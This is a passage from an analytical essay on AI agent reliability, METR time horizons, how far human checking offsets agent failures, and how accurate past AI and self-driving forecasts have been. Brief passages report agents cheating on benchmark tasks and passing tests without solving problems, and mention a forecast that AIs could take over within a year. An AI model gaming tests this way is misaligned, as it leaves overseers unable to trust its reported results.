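At 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table's middle column applies the formula to METR's 27 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon with a curve fitted to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

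METR's 80% horizons have been shorter than the formula gives. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, lists them for several models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies 44 minutes at 80%, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. For the earlier o3, the formula gives 30 minutes and METR found 20. The latest 50% horizon of 16 hours or more implies at least 5 hours at 80%, compared with METR's 3 to 4. The right-hand column therefore uses METR's type of curve and assumes the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still holds.

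The same formula gives an estimate of how long improvement might take. To go from 50% to 99% success on the same task, an agent needs a half-life 69 times as long, which is about six doublings, or 22 months at METR's present rate. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) requires a half-life ten times as long, which takes about a year. With the curve fitted to GPT-5, reaching 99% takes about 29 months and each further nine about 15. On either estimate, agents would gain nines faster than the roughly one every two years that Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

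### What could be wrong with the extrapolation

Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's newer conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish this either. Suppose an agent meets two kinds of task, one with a high constant hazard and one with a low one. It rarely completes long high-hazard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on the low-hazard kind. The overall hazard then appears to fall with task length, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. Researchers need to run the agent repeatedly on the same task to tell whether the hazard really falls as the agent works or only appears to because the tasks differ.

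Repeated runs of the same task agree surprisingly often. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases in METR's data, every run of a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another finding is that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally risky and the risk of failure stayed constant throughout each task.

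Zhao's own analysis found no good evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The results for five leading models in METR's original data suggest that it may rise, but they depend on several assumptions that can't be tested with that data. The results could also mean that human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

An agent with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on many individual tasks. In METR's example, which used tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needs the same job done every week can therefore test whether the agent can usually do it. This makes the agent more useful than one with a 50% chance of failing at every job.

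But "always" is based on about six runs. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 53% chance of completing six runs without failing. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. METR's data can be used to separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't, but they are little help in determining whether it reaches 99% or 99.9% reliability.

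There is even less evidence for the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

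For short tasks, how long a task takes people is no longer a useful guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Both estimates of the 99% horizon, 23 minutes and 6 minutes, fall within that range. An agent that fails on 3% of half-hour tasks may fail on nearly 3% of five-minute ones, so giving it shorter tasks might not raise its success rate to 99%.

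Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under various assumptions about those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would shift any date based on the trend by about four months.

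Cheating can also inflate the scores. Metavert reports that on the older tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted attempts to cheat.

### What happens in real work

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on agents outside benchmarks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help.

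| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's horizon would suggest. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours should complete 93% of three-hour tasks, or 86% with the curve fitted to GPT-5, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. So a month after OpenAI announced its "research intern" in September, the agent could not finish most half-day jobs alone.

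METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and clear tests, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. OpenAI's measure is also stricter in one way, because a researcher stepping in to change the plan counts against the agent, even though the agent may have succeeded anyway. But researchers can choose what to delegate, and they probably keep some jobs they expect the agent to fail at.

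The agents also improved only half as fast as METR's rate. Under Ord's formula, the rises from 23% to 46% and from 13% to 35% each mean that the agents' half-life grew about 1.9-fold in seven months, or doubled every seven or eight months. If that pace continued, going from 50% to 99% on the same work would take nearly four years, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take about two, close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla. This may understate the progress, because researchers tend to give better agents harder work, even if it would take a person the same amount of time.

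Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same data that influential forecasts have greatly overestimated agents. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's work are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as the one Google's imply. Naam's figures put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. A METR-style curve drawn through the two October figures in the table gives a similar horizon of about 17 minutes, although the curve starts at two-hour tasks and has to be extended far below them.

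Naam's comparison is weaker evidence against METR's results than its multiples suggest. Its benchmark side extrapolates those results from a general index of model ability instead of using horizons that METR measured. Some real tasks may also be impossible, as Naam notes. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent or person can reach an 80% success rate. A human success rate on OpenAI's tasks would help to settle this, but impossible requests alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

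Agents also fell short in other tests of realistic work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of model ability. Agents do worst on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

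### Can checking make up for unreliable agents?

An unreliable agent can still be part of a reliable process, because people can often check its work before anyone uses it, which they cannot do with a car's driving. The benefit of checking depends on why the agent fails.

Retries work best when failures are random. An agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each try, has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If it instead always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third, and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did, it still succeeds half the time on a single try. But ten tries raise that only to 67%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it can't do. Someone also has to recognise which of the ten attempts succeeded.

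Checking an agent's work in stages can reduce how much it has to redo. Suppose an agent completes a 27-hour job correctly half the time, and a check at the end catches nine in ten bad results and sends them back for a complete redo. Then 91% of the accepted results will be good, but the agent will do about 80% more work on average. If the job is instead split into 27 one-hour parts, each with an equally good check, Ord's formula implies that the agent gets each part right 97.5% of the time on the first try. With the checks, the whole job comes out right 93% of the time, and the extra work is only about 2%.

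The calculation assumes that the job divides neatly and that failures are random. Cotra points out that longer human projects are usually easier to divide, since several people can share a month's work but not the debugging of one small fault. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, they might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

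Automatic checks are also weak because retries favour whatever passes the check, whether or not it is correct. Suppose an agent properly solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts, and in another 5% passes the tests without solving it. If it keeps trying until the tests pass, a third of the results it delivers will be worthless. This weakness is worst on hard tasks, where real solutions are rarest and users most need the retries.

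Human review avoids some of this but takes time. If a failed attempt leaves the person with the whole job still to do, an agent saves time only when review takes less than the length of the job multiplied by the agent's success rate. For a three-hour task at OpenAI's 46% success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes. At 25% it is 45 minutes, and many reviewers would need longer than that to understand unfamiliar code. Computing can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

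Review also gets harder to do well as agents improve, because people who find a mistake in only one of every thousand results, rather than one of every two, may stop looking. Ford had a similar worry about drivers of Level 3 cars. Unlike those drivers, people reviewing an agent's work don't have to respond within seconds, and a company can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

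A commenter on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post in Gary Marcus's newsletter, writes that an agent with a 50% success rate is transformative for a developer who reviews the output and keeps the good results, but a disaster for a company that sends the output directly to customers. The commenter says unsupervised commercial use requires a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field, but gives no data for that range.

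Checking an agent's work helps most when it takes much less effort than doing the work and happens before a mistake can cause harm. Programming with good tests meets both conditions, as does searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Much AI research does too, since a failed experiment mostly wastes time and computing power. OpenAI says its people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents that fail half the time can therefore already speed up the company's research, while a taxi company couldn't use a car that failed on half its trips.

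Checking helps less when a good result is hard to recognise. Someone checking whether a business strategy is sound may have to repeat most of the analysis. METR's researchers could reject the agents' test designs because they were expert in designing such tests, but a customer without that expertise might have accepted the designs.

Human review helps least where an agent's action takes effect immediately, as when it sends a payment, deletes records from a live system or advises a caller about chest pain. A company can require approval for the riskiest actions, but it can't review everything at high volume. If an agent answers 100,000 customers a day and gets 99% right, a thousand receive a wrong answer. Reducing that to ten would require the agent itself to be 99.99% accurate, which would take about two years at METR's rate of improvement and about four at the rate implied by OpenAI's work.

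## Have AI forecasts erred in the same direction, and how far should dated claims be discounted?

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (January 2025), the journalist Timothy Lee wrote that the mood of the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. He recalled his excitement in May 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. He had begun covering self-driving cars more closely a year earlier because he thought they would soon become a large business. By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all kinds, roughly 6% of that maximum.

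Within two years of the minivan announcement, GM had dropped its launch date and Ford had admitted to being too optimistic, and Uber sold its self-driving division later in 2020. If AI had followed the same course, its companies would have been in retreat by the end of 2026, but they have grown very fast. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. By July 2026 it had reached $100 billion. Some AI executives named dates that proved too early, but most other forecasters underestimated progress.

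### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little in Todd's view. The result supports his own March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts and found several too slow.

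| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
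| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. The survey asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was nearly 30 years. AI solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

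Forecasters in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points at each of the next three steps gives 10%, while doubling it each time gives 32%.

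Even a deliberately aggressive scenario was nearly right. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that by the end of 2025 its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their preliminary figure by July 2026 was 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model scored 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

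Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result for others to check. Some of the grades depend on their choices. For example, METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory they say they had in mind, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one in their original graph, which contained an error. The scenario described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later because events can be late by much more than they can be early.

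Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard it is to tell, partway through a year, which way a forecast has erred. In mid-January 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance each of less than about 15 and more than about 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours by December.

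In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's January median and far below the March correction. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks, and unreleased models may do better. But Cotra's January forecast, which looked too slow in March, may turn out to have been about right.

Opinions about agents shifted just as quickly. In October 2025 Karpathy said a working agent was about ten years away. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, had just finished researching a video on why people expected AGI later than before, which he now calls perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Karpathy's remark suggests that he had expected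 slower progress, but he wasn't withdrawing his ten-year forecast, which was about agents that an employer would choose over a person.

### Claims that were too early

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Fortune (2024) noted then that his forecasts were often premature, especially about products he was trying to sell, and that he was by then selling an AI model. At the end of 2025, the best agents still failed about half the time at programming tasks that take a person five hours, so the claim was false on any ordinary reading. But Musk had said "my guess" and "probably", so this miss counts less against him than a miss on one of his 99% forecasts would.

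On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quoted this alongside Musk's earlier claim about AI "smarter than any one human" and argued that Musk had in essence just postponed the date by two years. The newer claim leaves out physical work, but it covers every digital task, whereas nobody can say exactly what the earlier one would require. Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply.

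Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast in March 2025 that is easier to check. He said that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it (Fortune (2025)). Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that the 90% forecast was probably wrong even on the most generous reading, which counts only code at Anthropic.

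The figures since then conflict. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic itself was reporting 80% by the middle of the year, according to 80,000 Hours, and more than 90% for September in its October securities filing. By its official figures, Anthropic reached 90% some 15 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, about a year later than he had predicted. His forecast was about all code everywhere, and other companies started further behind.

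Amodei's forecast was still closer to correct than many people expected in 2025. But the share of code AI writes overstates how much of the programming it does, because a programmer who types none of the code may still do much of the work by deciding what to build and checking the result.

### Who chose the questions?

A reader could reach the opposite verdict from Todd's by scoring different forecasts. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what its publisher, AI Forecast Ledger, considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had come due by August 2026, only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses were Musk's 2024 claim, Amodei's claim about code, OpenAI's Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists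 would be obsolete by 2021. Loud predictions are usually bold, so this method would find many dates that were too early even if most forecasters were too cautious. Lists of failed forecasts about self-driving cars have the same bias.

Surveys avoid this problem because their questions are written before anyone knows the answers. Epoch AI analysed one in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025.

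| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
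| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, predicted about half the actual revenue, and expected three times as much public concern as there was. Many people would instead have predicted that AI would improve quickly on tests but earn little because it is unreliable at real work. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that with an up-to-date figure, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra took the same survey and made similar errors, guessing somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

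These 421 people were far from typical. The organisers recruited most of them through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Todd made his forecast in August 2025 on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, where he was more optimistic than most. He expected 32% by the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early. Both groups were forecasting the same test, so whether AI forecasts look accurate or much too slow depends on whether the enthusiasts or the panel made them.

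Forecasts about the use of AI have erred in both directions, because they cover very different kinds of use. Revenue grows as soon as customers find a tool worth its price, even if they have to correct its mistakes. Replacing radiologists, or having agents join the workforce in Altman's sense, requires AI to do most of a job without people correcting it. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The forecasts about cars divide similarly. Waymo's first public driverless rides met a 2020 deadline, while Lyft's forecast that most of its rides would be driverless by 2021 failed completely.

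Cotra's ten other forecasts for 2026 allow a closer comparison of tidy and untidy tasks. Each pair has an easier task, which Cotra thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one, with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in August. AI had solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad and could play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. It had also proved enough new theorems that Cotra counted the harder mathematics forecast, a paper good enough for a top journal, as met in spirit. But it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and none was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

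Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. But the probabilities will have been right if AI reaches four of the easier five and one of the harder five by the end of December. Cotra also admits choosing the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Progress would probably have been slower on ten tasks with vague instructions and several people to please.

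The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this happening within 45 years. Other respondents were asked nearly the same question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave an even chance within 122 years.

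### What forecasters claim now

The most prominent current forecasts are about different things, so their dates can't be compared without their definitions.

| Forecast | What would exist | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A "superhuman AI researcher": a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
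| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Not stated separately |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 | Assumes it happens before 2100 |
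| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 2047 | The same |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | None stated |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The 50% chance by 2050 applies only if that happens. If we treat the two answers as one person's, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, if we interpolate between the panel's figures. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, so the panel must have thought AGI before 2028 very unlikely.

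Differences in definitions explain little of the gap. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires AI to beat top experts, a higher bar than the panel's 90th percentile, but the project's forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of being met within about a year. The first milestone is easier to meet than it sounds because it compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could meet it while still getting its best results from people and AI working together.

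The panel's recent record suggests that it underestimates AI progress. During the survey, its experts and superforecasters forecast that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts also gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. At METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The 2050 date could still be right, since an AI could do eight-hour programming tasks long before it could do every office job, but this evidence is a good reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier.

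The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year. In April Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. The large revision came less than three months later.

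The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then extrapolated recent trends in several simple ways, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

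A model that assigned a probability under 4% to what happened needs changing, and Lifland and colleagues admit they haven't worked out what was wrong with it. METR's estimate is also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The extrapolations also assume progress will continue at least at its recent pace, as GM's Ammann assumed in 2017.

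In 2015, Musk proposed judging whether progress is speeding up by whether predicted dates are getting closer. His own dates for self-driving were getting closer at the time, but they soon began to slip. By the same test, AI is now speeding up, since other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving cars, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. But forecasters who all react to the same report provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

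### What a company's statement is worth

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company will have a certain kind of AI by the end of next year, and the company then announces that it will. How much the announcement should change your mind depends on how much more likely the company was to make it if the date is right than if it is wrong. A company with investors to impress might make it 90% of the time if the date were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong.

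Imagine a hundred such cases. In 20 of them the date is right, and the company makes the announcement in 18. In the other 80 the date is wrong, and the company makes it in 56. You therefore hear 74 announcements, of which 18 are correct, so the probability rises from 20% to 18/74, or about 24%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which in its shortest form multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two chances:

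new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.7) = 0.25 × 1.29 ≈ 0.32, which is a probability of about 24%.

With the same numbers, silence is more informative than the announcement. The company would say nothing in 2 of the 20 cases where the date is right and in 24 of the 80 where it is wrong, so its silence should lower the probability that the date is right from 20% to 2/26, or about 8%. Outsiders got evidence of this kind in April 2019, when GM's chief executive declined to repeat the company's target for that year. Cruise abandoned the target three months later.

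If a speaker would name a near date regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio is 1 and hearing the date should not change our estimate. Musk's yearly forecasts of full autonomy came close to this. The ratio should be higher for a speaker who has no product to sell or who has named distant dates in the past.

Several companies naming the same year is weaker evidence if they were following one another. Five independent announcements like the one above would multiply the odds by 1.29 five times, raising the probability to 47%. But carmakers settled on 2021 within a few months of one another, probably because each was reacting to its rivals. If the other four would have followed the first whatever their engineers thought, the five announcements are no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 24%.

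The 90% and 70% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for AI companies. Measuring them would require a complete list of the companies' forecasts, including the modest ones that people have forgotten.

### Delay factors

A simpler method is to multiply the promised time by the delay factor for similar promises, which is the time they took divided by the time the forecaster allowed. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months, a delay factor of one to three.

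| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on a major mathematics problem | About 29 years | 21 months | About 0.06 |
| *AI 2027*, at 70–90% of its pace | – | – | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| AI company leaders, by Todd's rule | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |
| Amodei on 90% of code, counting only Anthropic | 6 months | 15 to 18 months | 2.5 to 3 |
| Ford's date, by the ten-city standard | 5.4 years | 9.5 years | 1.8 |
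| Tesla's promise of October 2016 | 14 months | Over 10 years so far | Over 8 |

The Ford figure is generous to Ford, because it measures how long Waymo took, and Ford never delivered anything. Tesla's factor for the promised coast-to-coast drive counts the time until December 2026. Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars as of that date, so the factor grows every month.

Musk's AI forecasts have a better record so far than his car forecasts. In April 2024 he predicted an AI milestone about 21 months away. If AI becomes superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, and one accepts that as the milestone he predicted, it will have taken about 2.2 times as long as he forecast.

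For a claim made in November 2026 about the end of 2027, Ford's factor moves the date to the end of 2028, Todd's upper limit of three moves it to the spring of 2030, and a factor of eight moves it to about 2036. That range is too wide for planning, but even 2036 is more than a decade earlier than the panel's median. Someone who starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast can't get to 2050 just by assuming that AI will be as late as Tesla. They need a separate reason to think that the project has misunderstood the problem. The project's forecasters also aren't company leaders, and they now think the dates they gave earlier in 2026 were too late, so it isn't obvious that their new dates should be moved later at all.

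Todd's factor probably understates how late AI companies will be, because he had only 18 months of results. A six-month forecast that comes true within those 18 months has a delay factor of at most three. One that takes five years will have a factor of ten, but for now it counts only as unfulfilled. Anyone who had calculated delay factors for self-driving cars in 2018 would have missed Tesla's for the same reason. Amodei and others have also made forecasts for several years ahead, and it is too early to score those.

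A factor also shouldn't be applied to a forecast that is already a probability. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% allows for AI arriving later than 2027, so making the date later would count the same doubt twice. A reader who distrusts the project can average its forecast with a more sceptical one. For example, the average of 50% and an invented 2%, weighted equally, is 26%.

### Why one technology is weak evidence

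The companies that misjudged driverless cars were all working on one technology, so their misses are not fully separate cases. Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how much this matters. If each of the 27 failures in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table were a separate case, the chance that the next forecast would also be too early would be 28/29, or 97%. If they all count as one case, it is 2/3, or 67%, not much more than the 50% the rule gives with no evidence. The companies did make some separate mistakes, so the right number of cases is more than one, but it is much closer to one than to 27.

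The recent run of forecasts that underestimated AI progress has the same weakness. By Todd's account, he and others made one misjudgment, about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Their errors on mathematics, programming and revenue largely resulted from it. If the trend had slowed in 2025, the same people using the same methods would probably have overestimated progress. So neither record justifies assuming that AI forecasts are always too early or always too late.

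A better reference class would cover many technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and use forecasts recorded in advance. It would also separate forecasts of a first success from forecasts of wide use. Until someone compiles one, it makes more sense to look for evidence about the particular claim.

The most useful evidence is evidence that would look different if the date were wrong. Outside measurements often meet this test better than the company's own statements. Suppose METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is three times as likely if superhuman AI researchers are coming in 2027 as it is if they aren't. Someone who put the probability of their arrival that year at 24% after hearing the company's announcement should then raise it to 49%. The factor of three is a guess, but METR's finding would have to be very weak evidence to shift the estimate less than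 the announcement did.

Statements that could harm the speaker if they prove wrong, such as bets or regulatory filings like GM's petition, also deserve more weight. Spending is weaker evidence, because a sincerely mistaken company, as Ford may have been, spends as much as one that is right.

OpenAI's records of its own agents may be the most relevant evidence for forecasts about AI researchers. In October 2026 the agents finished, without human help, 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. If they keep improving at the rate those records imply, they will finish about 75% of such tasks by the end of 2027, or about 93% at METR's faster rate. A company that had to rely on AI researchers alone would need them to handle projects lasting months. That seems unlikely if they finish only 75% of day-long tasks, but possible if they finish 93%, particularly if they could check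 and repeat their own experiments. OpenAI's next few updates should give an early indication of whether the forecast for 2027 is on course.
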